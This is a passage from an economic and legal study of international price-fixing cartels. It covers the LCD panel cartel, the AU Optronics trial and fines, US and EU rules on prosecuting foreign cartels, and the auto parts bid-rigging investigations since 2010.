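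The DRAM case should also have raised Samsung's estimate of p, the chance of exposure, because prosecutors often found one cartel while investigating another. Samsung's lawyers may have come across the panel cartel while working on the DRAM case, but this is a guess.

Amnesty Plus, which rewards a firm caught in one cartel for reporting another, probably mattered less. It could have reduced Samsung's DRAM fine only if Samsung had reported the panel cartel in time. But Samsung agreed to that fine in October 2005, and its staff were still naming panel prices in November.

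Immunity did not require Samsung to help its customers' lawyers immediately. In 2009, panel buyers suing the cartel learned from DOJ that one panel maker had a conditional leniency agreement. They asked a court to make that firm cooperate, as the 2004 act requires, or lose its claim to reduced damages. The court refused in its *Order Denying Direct Purchaser Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Amnesty Application Defendant* (2009). About three years after confessing, the applicant might still get reduced damages, though it had not given these buyers the help they wanted.

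### Seven guilty pleas

Seven firms pleaded guilty in the United States. *Expert Declaration of Robert Hall, Ph.D* (Hall 2012), by a Stanford economist whom AU Optronics hired for its sentencing, lists the fines on the four that had attended the crystal meetings.

| Firm | Sentenced | Affected commerce ($ million) | Guideline range ($ million) | Fine ($ million) | Reduction from bottom of range |
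|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG Display | December 2008 | 2,500 | 800–1,600 | 400 | 50% |
| Chunghwa | January 2009 | 358 | 114–229 | 65 | 43% |
| Chi Mei | February 2010 | 986 | 315–631 | 220 | 30% |
| HannStar | July 2010 | 107 | 30–60 | 30 | none |

The other three, Sharp, Hitachi and Epson, were Japanese firms that had not attended the crystal meetings. Sharp and Hitachi had fixed the prices of panels sold to Dell, and Epson had fixed the prices of those sold to Motorola. The U.S. Department of Justice's *AU Optronics Corporation Executive Convicted for Role in LCD Price-fixing Conspiracy* puts the fines on all eight convicted companies, including AU Optronics, at more than $1.39 billion. That leaves about $175 million for these three together.

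The reductions shrank with each sentencing. LG received a larger reduction than the 30 to 35 percent that the Division usually gave the second firm to cooperate, perhaps because it had come forward before the FBI raid. HannStar received no reduction below the minimum. By the summer of 2010, AU Optronics could therefore expect little reward for pleading guilty.

### Eight weeks in San Francisco

In June 2010 a grand jury charged AU Optronics, its American subsidiary and nine individuals. Four of the nine were fugitives when the trial opened on 9 January 2012 before Judge Susan Illston, so the jury heard the case against the two companies and five executives.

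Much of the evidence came from the other cartel members. Their managers had kept detailed notes of the meetings, and several testified. A vice president of Chunghwa told the jury that prices had risen "through our sincerity and collaboration". Michael Wong, who ran AU Optronics' American branch, testified that aligning prices with competitors had let him charge customers more.

Prosecutors also showed how an agreement in Asia reached an American customer. In November 2004 Hui Hsiung, the company's executive vice president, agreed on prices for Dell in a phone call with an LG executive. He emailed the prices to Wong and told him to delete the message after reading it. Hours later Wong offered Dell the same prices. Wong was at a meeting with HP when the FBI searched the Houston office two years later. He told a colleague to start deleting contacts and emails, then realised the FBI had probably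 already taken his own computer.

AU Optronics argued unsuccessfully that the indictment should have alleged an intent to harm American trade, and it failed to keep the material from the FBI search out of the trial. Its economist, Bruce Deal, testified that the company had not overcharged anyone, which he considered inconsistent with joining a price-fixing agreement. Under American law, however, a price-fixing agreement is illegal whether or not it succeeds.

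On 13 March 2012 the jury convicted both companies, along with Hsiung and AU Optronics' president, Hsuan Bin Chen. It acquitted Lai-Juh Chen and Tsannrong Lee and could not agree on Steven Leung, a senior manager in the desktop display business. A second jury convicted Leung after a three-week retrial later that year. According to the US Department of Justice, Judge Illston sentenced him to two years in prison and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the convictions from the first trial in 2014, rejecting the argument that US law did not apply to a cartel run from Taiwan.

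### Working out the fine

The ordinary maximum fine for a company is $100 million, but the law also allows a fine of up to twice the gain or loss from the offence. In a plea agreement, the two sides can agree on a fine above $100 million. AU Optronics went to trial, so prosecutors had to prove the gain to the jury beyond reasonable doubt. The jury found that the cartel's members had together gained at least $500 million from sales in the United States, which raised the maximum fine to $1 billion.

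AU Optronics argued on appeal that only its own gain should count. Prosecutors replied that the statute refers to gain by "any person", and the appeals court upheld the fine. Leffler put the company's overcharge at more than 19 percent of sales, or about $445 million on the $2.34 billion of sales the prosecutors counted. Doubling that would still have allowed a fine of up to $890 million. But the jury had decided only the collective gain, so if the company had won its argument, its maximum fine might have fallen back to $100 million.

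AU Optronics also argued that the fines on all the members together could not exceed twice their total gain. The Associated Press (2012) reported that the company's lawyers wanted a fine of no more than $285 million. They probably started from the $1 billion limit and subtracted the $715 million in fines that the four other firms from the crystal meetings had already received.

The maximum only limits the fine. Judges start from the sentencing guidelines, which, as in Hynix's case, multiply a base fine of 20 percent of affected commerce by a factor for culpability. Half of the 20 percent stands for the average overcharge, and the rest covers other harm, such as the loss to people who did not buy at the higher price. AU Optronics had the highest category of factors, from 2 to 4, because it had more than 5,000 employees, its top managers took part and it had neither reported the offence nor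 cooperated. If C is the affected commerce, the recommended fine therefore lies between

2 × 0.2 × C = 0.4C and 4 × 0.2 × C = 0.8C.

The experts disagreed enormously about C. The table applies the formula to their main figures and to two narrower versions of the prosecutors' estimate.

| Sales counted | C ($ million) | Recommended fine ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors' full estimate | 2,340 | 936–1,872, capped at 1,000 |
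| Only panels for Dell, HP and Apple | 1,510 | 604–1,208, capped at 1,000 |
| Prosecutors' estimate without the last ten months | 1,380 | 552–1,104, capped at 1,000 |
| Hall's highest estimate | 797 | 319–638 |
| Hall's lowest estimate | 151 | 60–121 |

Leffler started with the panels AU Optronics had sold to Dell, HP and Apple that ended up in the United States, then added an estimate for other brands, such as Acer and Toshiba, which had 38 percent of the American computer market. Hall counted only panels shipped or billed to the United States or sold to American companies. For his lower figures, he also excluded sales to Samsung and LG, and panels whose prices did not appear in the notes of a crystal meeting that month.

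Some of Hall's exclusions are hard to defend. He counted one notebook panel in January and March 2002 but not in February, although he produced no evidence that its price had changed much in between. He also excluded sales if AU Optronics had listened to its rivals' target prices without giving its own. Yet after doing so in November 2005, AU Optronics charged the second-highest average price among the cartel members for the panel discussed.

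Hall also argued that Samsung and LG had no reason to pay AU Optronics an inflated price, because both could make their own panels. Since they paid about the same as everyone else, he concluded that nobody had paid an inflated price. The argument holds only if the two firms had spare capacity or could credibly threaten to build it, but a new factory cost over a billion dollars and took years. The 3 percent cap on internal discounts also suggests that the members had tried to keep prices up even within their own groups.

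AU Optronics had a better case on how prosecutors counted its sales. In the earlier plea deals, prosecutors had left out panels in computers sold by foreign brands because they lacked the data, but they counted those panels against AU Optronics, the one firm that went to trial. Including them was reasonable, since American buyers of Acer laptops paid for the panels too, but it made AU Optronics look worse than firms whose sales prosecutors had measured more narrowly.

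The last ten months of the cartel accounted for 41 percent of the disputed sales. Emails show firms were still coordinating prices during those months, and courts generally presume a cartel affects every sale while it lasts. But Leffler's own comparison found much lower margins after the group meetings stopped, which suggests the one-to-one meetings did less damage.

Hall also proposed replacing the guidelines' 10 percent overcharge with 1.8 percent. His highest sales figure, with a small addition for lost purchases, then gives a base fine of only $15 million. He calculated the 1.8 percent by dividing the jury's damages in a civil trial against Toshiba by the claimants' purchases, so it reflects that jury's award and not a study of AU Optronics' prices.

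### The sentences

Prosecutors asked for a $1 billion fine against AU Optronics and ten years in prison for Chen and Hsiung. On 20 September 2012 Judge Illston fined the company $500 million, matching Roche's record fine in the vitamins case, and sentenced each man to three years in prison and a $200,000 fine. She also put the company on probation for three years and ordered it to set up an antitrust compliance program, according to May (2012), in *AU Optronics Fined $500 Million for Fixing Prices of TFT-LCD Panels*.

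The fine was barely half the minimum based on the prosecutors' figures, but it fell within the range based on Hall's highest estimate. Elias (2012) reported that the judge rejected the larger fine because AU Optronics had already paid millions to settle a class action and still faced other lawsuits, so the size of the fine does not show that she accepted Hall's estimate. She thought the executives deserved less than ten years because they had not acted for personal gain.

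HannStar, the last of the crystal-meeting firms to be sentenced after a plea, paid a fine of 28 percent of its affected commerce. At that rate, AU Optronics would have been fined about $423 million on its $1.51 billion of sales to the big American computer makers, which is close to the basis used in the pleas. On Hall's figure of $797 million, the fine would have been about $224 million. By this estimate, refusing to plead guilty added between $77 million and $276 million to the company's fine.

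If AU Optronics had foreseen a fine of $500 million, a 15 percent chance of acquittal would have justified the trial in the first case and a 55 percent chance in the second. If it had expected the full $1 billion, it would have needed a much higher chance of acquittal. These estimates exclude legal costs and the effect on damages claims.

The executives risked more than the company did by going to trial. By the time of Leung's conviction, American courts had sentenced executives in the LCD cases to a total of 4,871 days in prison. Excluding Chen and Hsiung, the sentences averaged about nine months each for up to ten people who had pleaded guilty. Chen and Hsiung each got four times as much, although they were also more senior than most. Lai-Juh Chen and Lee went free, so two of the five gained from the trial.

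### Decisions in Brussels, Seoul and Beijing

| Authority | Decision | Total penalties | Treatment of Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | December 2010 | €649 million | full immunity |
| Korea Fair Trade Commission | 2011 | 194 billion won (about $180 million) | full exemption |
| China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | January 2013 | 353 million yuan (about $57 million) | penalised |

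The European Commission had been investigating since 2006, according to BetaNews' *EU fines LCD price fixing cartel $857M, Samsung given immunity* (2010). The Commission dated the end of the cartel to February 2006, about when the group meetings stopped, but the American charges ran until December. If the American court had used the European date, AU Optronics' affected commerce would have fallen from $2.34 billion to roughly $1.38 billion. The minimum recommended fine would still have been $552 million, more than the judge imposed.

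In Korea, Samsung confessed to its own government. Yulchon, the law firm that represented Samsung, reported in *Antitrust Team Obtains Full Exemption from Sanctions for Samsung Electronics* (2011) that the company escaped both the fine and any corrective order. Computerwoche nevertheless listed a fine of 97.2 billion won for Samsung and its affiliates, the largest of all, compared with 65.5 billion for LG and 28.5 billion for AU Optronics. The Korean authority seems to have calculated Samsung's fine and then waived it. If the waiver also covered the affiliates, Korea collected only about half of the announced total.

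Leffler, for the prosecution, estimated that the six firms had overcharged buyers worldwide by more than $12 billion, but Hall found no measurable overcharge by AU Optronics. The firms' fines in the United States, Europe, Korea and China came to less than a fifth of Leffler's estimate, although customers also won compensation. Even if the true overcharge was only a quarter of that estimate, it would still have exceeded the fines.

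*Cartel Enforcement Comes of Age in China* (Monaghan, 2013) reports that China punished all six firms. Samsung was penalized despite having immunity elsewhere. The NDRC acted under the Price Law because China's antimonopoly law took effect only in 2008, after the cartel had ended.

It remains unconfirmed whether AU Optronics was the first to report the cartel to the NDRC. If it was, the company confessed in China while fighting the case in the United States. That could have been sensible, because Samsung had already reported first in the United States, Europe and Korea, and China was one of the few places where AU Optronics could still hope to do so. The American guilty pleas had also made the cartel public by the end of 2008, so staying silent in China after that would have protected very little. But if AU Optronics confessed there before the San Francisco jury reached its verdict in March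 2012, it risked American prosecutors or claimants learning of the confession and using it.

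## Court limits on punishing foreign price-fixing, 1997 to 2026

AU Optronics argued on appeal that US law did not apply to a cartel run from Taiwan. A Japanese paper maker had lost a similar argument in 1997. Since then, American courts have let prosecutors punish price-fixing agreed abroad but have restricted the damages that customers can claim for it.

### Fax paper sold in Japan

In 1995 a US grand jury charged Nippon Paper Industries with fixing the price of fax paper. Prosecutors alleged that in 1990 the company and its competitors had met in Japan and agreed on prices for North America. The manufacturers allegedly sold the paper in Japan to independent trading houses, which had to charge the agreed prices when they resold it in North America. The trial judge dismissed the charge because Nippon Paper's alleged conduct had all taken place in Japan.

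In *United States of America v. Nippon Paper Industries Co., Ltd* (Selya, 1997), the federal appeals court in Boston, the First Circuit, reinstated a criminal indictment for price-fixing abroad. The Supreme Court had already held in *Hartford Fire* that customers could sue over foreign conduct that was meant to affect the United States and did so substantially. Criminal and civil price-fixing cases rest on the same sentence of the Sherman Act, and the First Circuit saw no principled way to read it differently in a criminal case.

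The Japanese government supported Nippon Paper. Both objected that no American court had allowed such a prosecution before, and the company argued that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The First Circuit replied that the lack of precedent did not bar the prosecution and that *Hartford Fire* had left no real doubt. Japanese law also prohibited the conduct, so the company did not face conflicting legal demands. The court warned that a ruling for Nippon Paper would encourage cartels to put as many borders as possible between themselves and their victims.

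Judge Lynch agreed with the result but was more cautious, noting that other countries may find a criminal prosecution more intrusive than a civil claim. She thought this prosecution reasonable because the cartel had targeted only North America, so Japan had no consumers of its own to protect and perhaps only the United States had enough reason to act. She added that a cartel's home country might have a stronger interest if its own consumers were harmed. That would apply to worldwide cartels like the one in vitamins, but the majority's reasoning contained no such limit.

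The sums were small. In 1990, Nippon Paper had sold about $6.1 million of the paper for import into the United States, in a North American market of about $100 million. According to *Nippon Paper Company*, a case study of the trial, prosecutors said the meetings had raised American prices by 10 percent, which would mean an overcharge of at most about $550,000 on the company's sales.

Nippon Paper denied wrongdoing and was never convicted, but the ruling mattered to other foreign firms. When Rhône-Poulenc confessed two years after it, European companies already had good reason to think that American prosecutors could charge them over meetings held in Zurich or Basel.

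### Vitamin buyers in Ecuador, Panama and Ukraine

In the next big case, foreign companies that had bought vitamins from the cartel outside the United States sought the triple damages available to American buyers. The named claimants came from Ukraine, Ecuador and Panama, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Ralf Michaels on Empagran's Empire*. One of them, Empagran, made animal feed in Ecuador, where the law did not let it sue a cartel for damages.

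The vitamins cartel had clearly raised prices in America, so the dispute was over the second condition of the FTAIA, the 1982 act, which requires this American effect to give rise to "a claim". The foreign buyers argued that any claim was enough, including the one American customers plainly had. The Pink Sheet (2004) reported that the Supreme Court rejected this reading as contrary to the purpose of the law.

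Lower courts had disagreed about whether foreign customers could sue in America over price-fixing. The Second Circuit had let foreign customers of the auction houses Sotheby's and Christie's sue. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court reasoned that a cartel left undeterred abroad was more likely to succeed in America too. An appeals court in Washington followed similar reasoning in the vitamins case, by two votes to one, but another in New Orleans had rejected a suit by a Norwegian oil company.

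In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche Ltd. v. Empagran S.A.* (2004), the US Supreme Court ruled against the foreign buyers. It held that when a cartel harms customers both in America and abroad, US antitrust law does not cover a claim based only on the foreign harm if that harm is independent of the American harm. All eight participating justices agreed on the outcome, according to Mondaq's *Empagran US Supreme Court Limits Overseas Reach of Antitrust Laws*.

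Justice Breyer's opinion relied on respect for other countries, because applying American law to foreign conduct always risks interfering with how they regulate their own economies. He thought that risk was justified when the conduct harmed Americans but saw little justification when the harm was purely foreign. He asked why American law should replace the decisions of Canada, Britain or Japan about how to protect their own customers.

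Ralf Michaels, a law professor, objected that the claimants did not come from those countries. He argued that the ruling mainly protected companies in rich countries from customers they had overcharged in poorer ones. Michaels had co-written a brief supporting the buyers, but his objection is fair, because a court that respects Ecuador's choice not to allow damages claims also leaves Ecuadorian buyers without compensation.

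### Do wider damages discourage confession?

The US government had opposed the foreign buyers, partly because firms would be less willing to apply for leniency if confessing to US authorities exposed them to triple damages on sales worldwide. Connor (2004), in *Extraterritoriality of the Sherman Act and Deterrence of Private International Cartels*, reports that seven foreign governments also objected and feared for their own leniency programs.

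Connor, the economist who studied the vitamins cartel, took the opposite side. He estimated that the cartel had earned $9–13 billion worldwide and that its members would pay $4.4–5.6 billion in fines and damages. The estimate for fines and damages is well above the $2.8 billion in main American and European penalties because it covers more cases. He concluded that the penalties had recovered at most half of the profit, though his highest penalty figure is 62 percent of his lowest profit figure. In either case, the cartel was still profitable after penalties. He expected foreign claims to at least triple the damages cartels paid and to give buyers in many more countries a reason to look for cartels.

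He also argued that the foreign and American harms were not independent. If vitamins had stayed cheap in Ecuador, traders could have bought them there and shipped them to the United States, so the cartel had to raise prices everywhere to keep them high in America. The Supreme Court had assumed that the harms were independent and left the appeals court to consider whether they were linked. The appeals court ruled against the buyers in 2005.

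Connor's paper was an expanded brief for the foreign buyers, and the governments were defending their own programs, so neither side was neutral. The earlier formula helps separate their arguments. Worldwide sales of the cartelised vitamins were about 3.5 times American sales. If letting foreign buyers sue multiplied the damages in the first example by the same factor, a firm without leniency would owe $525 million instead of $150 million. The table shows how high the risk of exposure must be before confessing becomes the better choice.

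| Who can claim damages in the US | Confessing firm owes triple damages | Confessing firm owes only actual loss on its own sales |
|---|---|---|
| American customers only | 54% | 28% |
| Customers worldwide | 76% | 31% |

The governments were right about the law at the time. Firms with immunity still owed triple damages, and on these figures foreign claims would have made confessing much less attractive. But the act that reduced those damages became law on 22 June 2004, eight days after the ruling. If its limit had also covered foreign buyers, their claims would have raised the threshold by only three percentage points.

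Foreign claims would also have made joining a cartel riskier. At a 15 percent chance of exposure, a firm's expected loss would have risen from $58.5 million to about $115 million. Connor therefore had the stronger argument about deterrence once the 2004 act was in force, but the objection remained that the United States would be overriding the laws of other countries, some of whose governments had asked it not to.

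### One panel, three routes

The LCD cases show how much can depend on where a product is sold. In *Motorola Mobility LLC v. AU Optronics Corporation* (Posner, 2014), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, gave the example of a cartel that raises the price of a phone part from $10 to $12. The $10 roughly reflects an LCD panel's share of a phone's cost.

If the cartel sells the panel to Motorola in the United States, the sale is import commerce, so ordinary US antitrust law applies and Motorola can claim three times the $2 overcharge. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, first upheld the AU Optronics convictions on this ground alone, in *United States v. Hsiung* (2014). AU Optronics had imported more than a million panels a month into the United States. The company argued that it was not an importer, but the court thought selling panels to American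 buyers was enough.

If the cartel sells the panel to Motorola's subsidiary in China, which builds it into a phone and ships the phone to America, Motorola is the importer. The FTAIA then applies, and it requires the price-fixing to have a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on American trade. In January 2015 the Ninth Circuit amended its opinion in *United States v. Hui Hsiung* (McKeown, 2014) and also upheld the convictions on this basis. vLex's *Supreme Court Leaves Standing Decisions On Foreign Antitrust Conduct* notes that the court gave weight to the panels' substantial share of the cost of the finished products.

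The court also held that prosecutors who rely on such an effect must allege and prove it. After the verdict, AU Optronics' lawyers argued that a 2010 Supreme Court ruling on securities law meant that antitrust law did not reach foreign conduct at all. The court refused to consider this argument because the same lawyers had asked the trial judge to instruct the jury according to *Hartford Fire*, so it left that question open.

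Courts have disagreed about what makes an effect "direct". The Ninth Circuit required the effect to be an immediate consequence of the conduct. The Seventh Circuit, in words quoted by McDermott Will & Emery, required only a "reasonably proximate causal nexus". In Motorola's case, the Seventh Circuit assumed that the effect was direct enough but doubted that it was large. If the subsidiary and Motorola each passed on the extra $2, the American price of a $150 phone would rise to $152, an increase of 1.33 percent.

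Motorola still lost, because the Chinese subsidiary had paid the cartel's price, and had done so abroad. Motorola had set up its subsidiaries as separate companies and treated them as separate for tax, so it could not claim their losses as its own. Also, under the Supreme Court's 1977 *Illinois Brick* ruling, only a cartel's direct customers can claim damages under federal antitrust law. The rule means courts don't have to work out how much of an overcharge each company in a supply chain passed on. Motorola's own expert said the company had raised its American phone prices by more than its costs had risen, so it may have profited.

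On the last route, the Chinese subsidiary sells the phone outside the United States, so the panel never enters the country and US antitrust law does not cover its sale.

| Route | Share of Motorola's panels | Can US prosecutors act? | Can Motorola claim US damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold to Motorola in the US | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| Sold to a foreign subsidiary, phone shipped to the US | 42% | Yes, if the effect is direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable | No |
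| Sold to a foreign subsidiary, phone sold abroad | 57% | No | No |

Motorola said it had bought more than $5 billion worth of panels from the cartel. If prices were similar on all three routes, about $2.15 billion worth ended up in the United States, but Motorola could claim damages on only about $50 million worth.

The Ninth and Seventh Circuits' rulings on the LCD cartel mostly fit together, although Law360's *Much Ado About Injury* (2015) called them seemingly contradictory. Prosecutors have to prove an effect on American trade, while a claimant must also show that this effect gave rise to its own claim. The Seventh Circuit withdrew an earlier opinion against Motorola, issued in March 2014, at the urging of the Department of Justice, which wanted to protect its power to prosecute. The final opinion explicitly protected that power.

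The court justified the difference partly by how the two kinds of case affect other countries. Prosecutors consider foreign governments' views before they bring charges, and a lawyer quoted in the opinion said that no country had objected to the LCD prosecutions. Private claimants have no reason to hold back from suing. The court also suggested that American companies could buy parts directly if they wanted to keep the right to sue. This is little help to people who buy phones, who pay more because of the cartel but have no federal damages claim. Deterring cartels that fix the price of parts therefore depends heavily on fines and prison.

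The Motorola ruling reduced the damages a foreign parts maker faced, whether or not it confessed. If both damages figures in the first example fell by half, the threshold for confessing would fall only from 28 to 27 percent. The ruling did little to weaken the incentive to confess, because the fine and the prison risk remained.

### Qualified effects in Europe

The *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1988 allowed the European Commission to fine foreign firms that implemented their cartel in Europe. This test is awkward to apply to air freight. If airlines agree on a fuel surcharge in Hong Kong and a local forwarder pays it there, it is hard to say that the airlines implemented the agreement in Europe, even if the goods are flown to Frankfurt and cost more when they arrive.

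The Commission can also rely on what EU courts call qualified effects, which means showing that the cartel would foreseeably have immediate and substantial effects in the EU or the wider European Economic Area. In its air cargo rulings of 26 February 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that the Commission does not need to prove the cartel was implemented within Europe if it can prove such effects (Slaughter and May, *Court of Justice upholds airfreight cartel fines*, 2026). The General Court had upheld the fines for inbound flights using qualified effects alone, and the Court of Justice found no error in that.

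This should also make it easier to fine a cartel whose members agree not to sell in Europe, since the implementation test may not cover such an agreement. The Commission would still have to prove the effects on European buyers, and the files it needed might all be in Asia or America. An insider's confession would then be as useful as it was in the air cargo case.

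## The auto parts cartels since 2010

The investigation of car parts also began with insiders. At least two makers of wire harnesses, the bundles of cables that carry power and signals around a car, had already confessed when American, European and Japanese authorities raided makers of the part in February 2010. Over seven years the inquiry spread to nearly 60 kinds of part, according to Morgan Lewis' *Automotive Parts Investigation Summary*. The suppliers had run many separate cartels, often with two or three members, and some suppliers belonged to several at once.

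### Rigging a request for quotation

A carmaker planning a new model sends suppliers a request for quotation that specifies each part in detail. Connor (2012) points out in *Multiple Prosecutions Point to Huge Damages from Auto-Parts Cartels* that this made rigging bids easier, because the offers differed almost only in price. The winner usually kept the contract for several years, until the carmaker redesigned the model. Two suppliers therefore had to agree only on who would win and how much more the other would ask.

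In an Australian case, Toyota's local subsidiary asked for quotations for a minor change to the 2002 Camry. A subsidiary of Yazaki, a Japanese supplier, provided the car's main engine-room harness. The Federal Court of Australia (2017) declared that on 28 April 2003 this supplier reached an understanding with its rival, a subsidiary of Sumitomo Electric. Three days later, Yazaki's subsidiary told the rival its current price, and the two discussed how far Sumitomo's quotation would exceed it. For example, if Yazaki was charging $100, Sumitomo might quote $108, and Yazaki could keep the contract without cutting its price.

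The Japanese parent companies had a broader agreement. Whenever a carmaker requested quotations for harnesses, they agreed which of them would supply it and at what price, according to Conventus Law (2018). The judge called Yazaki's conduct "deliberate, sophisticated and devious", according to the ACCC, Australia's competition authority. He noted that Yazaki had manipulated even the components of its prices to avoid suspicion.

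Suppliers also coordinated their answers when carmakers later asked for price adjustments, and they met to check that everyone kept to the agreement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Nine Automobile Parts Manufacturers and Two Executives Agree to Plead Guilty* adds that they used code names and met in remote places.

Connor suspected that Nissan had gained from a cartel. Calsonic Kansei, a supplier largely owned by Nissan, rigged bids for parts that it sold only to Fuji Heavy Industries, the maker of Subaru cars. This raised costs for Fuji, a competitor of Nissan, but Connor offered no evidence that Nissan knew. Nissan was also a victim, because two other suppliers, Mitsuba and Denso, rigged its tender for windshield wipers in March 2003.

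### Five cartels in one product

Europe had five cartels in wire harnesses alone, according to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 10 lipca 2013 r* (2013), the Polish text of its official summary of the decision. In the table, SYS is S-Y Systems Technologies, and Leoni is a German supplier.

| Customer | Members | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota | Sumitomo, Yazaki, Furukawa | March 2000–August 2009 |
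| Honda | Sumitomo, Yazaki, Furukawa | March 2001–September 2009 |
| Nissan | Sumitomo, Yazaki | September–November 2006 |
| Renault, one tender | Sumitomo, SYS | September 2004–March 2006 |
| Renault, another tender | Sumitomo, SYS, Leoni | May–December 2009 |

The pattern was similar for parts built around small electric motors. Connor describes an order by Japan's competition authority, the Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC), against seven companies that rigged bids for generators, starters, wipers and radiator fans. No more than four of them colluded on any one part, and often only two did. Only Denso took part in all four markets.

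A two-member cartel is fairly safe from exposure, but a supplier that belongs to several is much more likely to have at least one exposed. If a supplier is in four cartels, each with an independent 15 percent chance of exposure, that likelihood is about 48 percent.

### Who confessed first

DOJ did not name its immunity recipients in these cases, so the best evidence about how the cases began comes from other authorities. Before the raids, Sumitomo applied to the European Commission for immunity and Furukawa applied for leniency. The Commission gave Sumitomo immunity for revealing all five harness cartels.

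Furukawa escaped a fine in Japan because its tip had launched the investigation there, according to the European Rubber Journal, while Sumitomo had to pay one. In Canada, the Competition Bureau's *Thirteenth guilty plea concludes auto parts bid-rigging investigations* (2018) dates the start of the investigation to 2009, when the Bureau learned of illegal activity in the industry through its immunity program. The Bureau did not say who informed it, but the informant was probably not Furukawa or Yazaki, because both later pleaded guilty in Canada.

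Sumitomo was probably the first to confess to any authority. It stopped taking part in the last Renault cartel on 20 October 2009, two months before SYS and Leoni did, and a firm that seeks immunity normally has to leave the cartel. By September 2013 DOJ had charged 20 suppliers, including the Japanese harness makers Yazaki, Furukawa and Fujikura, but not Sumitomo. Most likely, Sumitomo reported the harness cartels abroad in the autumn of 2009, perhaps to Canada first, and Furukawa followed by early 2010. This timing is consistent with the American charge against Furukawa, which dates its involvement to at least January 2010.

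Connor also heard a different account, in which European carmakers complained in late 2009 that harness makers were not answering their requests for quotations. Both accounts could be true. Connor does not identify the carmakers, but Renault's tender was under way that year, and a suspicious customer would have given Sumitomo a good reason to confess.

### From the raids to 48 convictions

The Commission began its inspections on 24 February 2010, according to Evertiq's *European Wire Harnesses suppliers raided*. The Los Angeles Times' *Two more Japanese auto parts makers admit to price-fixing scheme* reported that in the same month FBI agents searched the Michigan offices of Yazaki, Denso and Tokai Rika, and investigators in Japan searched Yazaki's head office. According to Connor, the raids concerned wire harnesses, instrument panels and fuel senders, which measure the fuel in a tank.

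Furukawa was the first to plead guilty in the United States. On 29 September 2011 it agreed to pay a $200 million fine, and three of its executives accepted prison terms of up to 18 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Furukawa Electric Co. Ltd. and Three Executives Agree to Plead Guilty*. Its leniency application in Brussels had not given it immunity in the United States.

In January 2012 Yazaki agreed to pay $470 million and Denso $78 million. Four Yazaki executives accepted prison terms of 15 months to two years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Yazaki Corp., Denso Corp. and Four Yazaki Executives Agree to Plead Guilty*. In *Acting Assistant Attorney General Sharis A. Pozen Speaks at the Briefing*, the acting head of the Antitrust Division called the auto parts investigation the largest criminal investigation in the Division's history.

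Eight smaller pleas followed, and on 26 September 2013 DOJ announced nine more, with fines totaling more than $740 million. DOJ estimated that the nine firms' cartels had affected over $5 billion of parts and 25 million American cars. The table compares the largest of these fines with the affected sales that Morgan Lewis lists.

| Firm | Charged | Parts | Affected sales ($ million) | Fine ($ million) | Fine as share of sales |
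|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furukawa | September 2011 | Harnesses | 839 | 200 | 24% |
| Yazaki | January 2012 | Harnesses, instrument panels, fuel senders | 2,075 | 470 | 23% |
| Denso | January 2012 | Electronic control units, heater controls | 448 | 78 | 17% |
| Hitachi Automotive | September 2013 | Starters, alternators and other engine parts | 650 | 195 | 30% |
| Mitsubishi Electric | September 2013 | Starters, alternators, ignition coils | 678 | 190 | 28% |
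| Mitsuba | September 2013 | Wipers, starters, other small motors | 2,400 | 135 | 6% |
| JTEKT | September 2013 | Bearings, electric steering | 403 | 103 | 26% |
| NSK | September 2013 | Bearings | 355 | 68 | 19% |

Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric paid a larger share than Denso had, as expected, because the Division gives smaller discounts to companies that cooperate later. Mitsuba paid by far the smallest share, which is puzzling because one of its executives in the United States had ordered the destruction of evidence and the company also pleaded guilty to obstruction.

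By September 2013, DOJ had charged 20 companies and 21 executives and obtained more than $1.6 billion in fines. Morgan Lewis puts the final totals at 48 companies, 65 individuals and more than $2.9 billion. Thirty executives received prison terms averaging about 15 months. Cases against the other 35 were still pending, including some against executives who had stayed in Japan. The count of nearly 60 parts is slightly inflated because it includes wiper systems and the ballasts for certain headlamps twice, under different names.

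### Why one confession led to the next

The raids seem to have stopped collusion on parts well beyond those the authorities were looking for. According to the American charges, cartels in starters, ignition coils, radiators and air conditioning compressors all lasted until at least February 2010. "At least" allows for later contacts, but so many matching dates suggest that the raids frightened managers into stopping. But the bearings cartel lasted until July 2011, when the JFTC began investigating it, and one in anti-vibration rubber parts lasted until May 2012.

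As in the DRAM case, the end of the collusion made confession more attractive. In the first worked example, it lowers the risk of exposure at which a firm has reason to confess from 28 to 13 percent. After February 2010, a supplier that saw even a modest risk of exposure therefore had reason to report its other cartels.

Searches increased that risk. The FBI searched Denso and Tokai Rika in an inquiry into harnesses, instrument panels and fuel senders, but both later pleaded guilty over heater control panels. Agents may have found the evidence during the searches, or a cooperating firm may have supplied it.

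According to the law firm Bird & Bird, quoted by Connor, companies under investigation then audited their other divisions and reported whatever they found. Each part had its own cartel, and immunity was available to the first firm to report each one, so a firm that was too late for harnesses might still be first for radiators. Under Amnesty Plus, reporting the radiator cartel could also reduce the firm's fine for harnesses.

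Suppliers did this widely. In Canada, ten cooperating parties held 164 markers by October 2011, or about 16 each. The number of cartels may have been smaller, since several firms could seek markers for the same part and a cautious lawyer might request one before the audit was complete.

Guilty pleas drew in more firms. Furukawa, Yazaki and Denso all promised to help investigate the whole industry, so prosecutors could question their staff about parts the pleas did not cover. Every supplier that had colluded with one of them could tell from the plea announcement that its partner was now cooperating, and so had reason to confess quickly.

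Leaving something out was risky. Hitachi pleaded guilty over nine kinds of part in 2013, and prosecutors charged it again in August 2016.

Damages may have deterred these suppliers less than they deterred other cartel members. Connor found that direct customers had filed few class actions by late 2012, partly because the victims were a handful of large carmakers. Some carmakers also had close ties to their suppliers. Toyota owned 23 percent of Denso, so part of any compensation it won from Denso would have come out of its own investment. But dealers and consumers did sue, and claimants of all kinds had filed about 45 proposed class actions in the United States by the end of January 2012.

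### Denso's part in the chain

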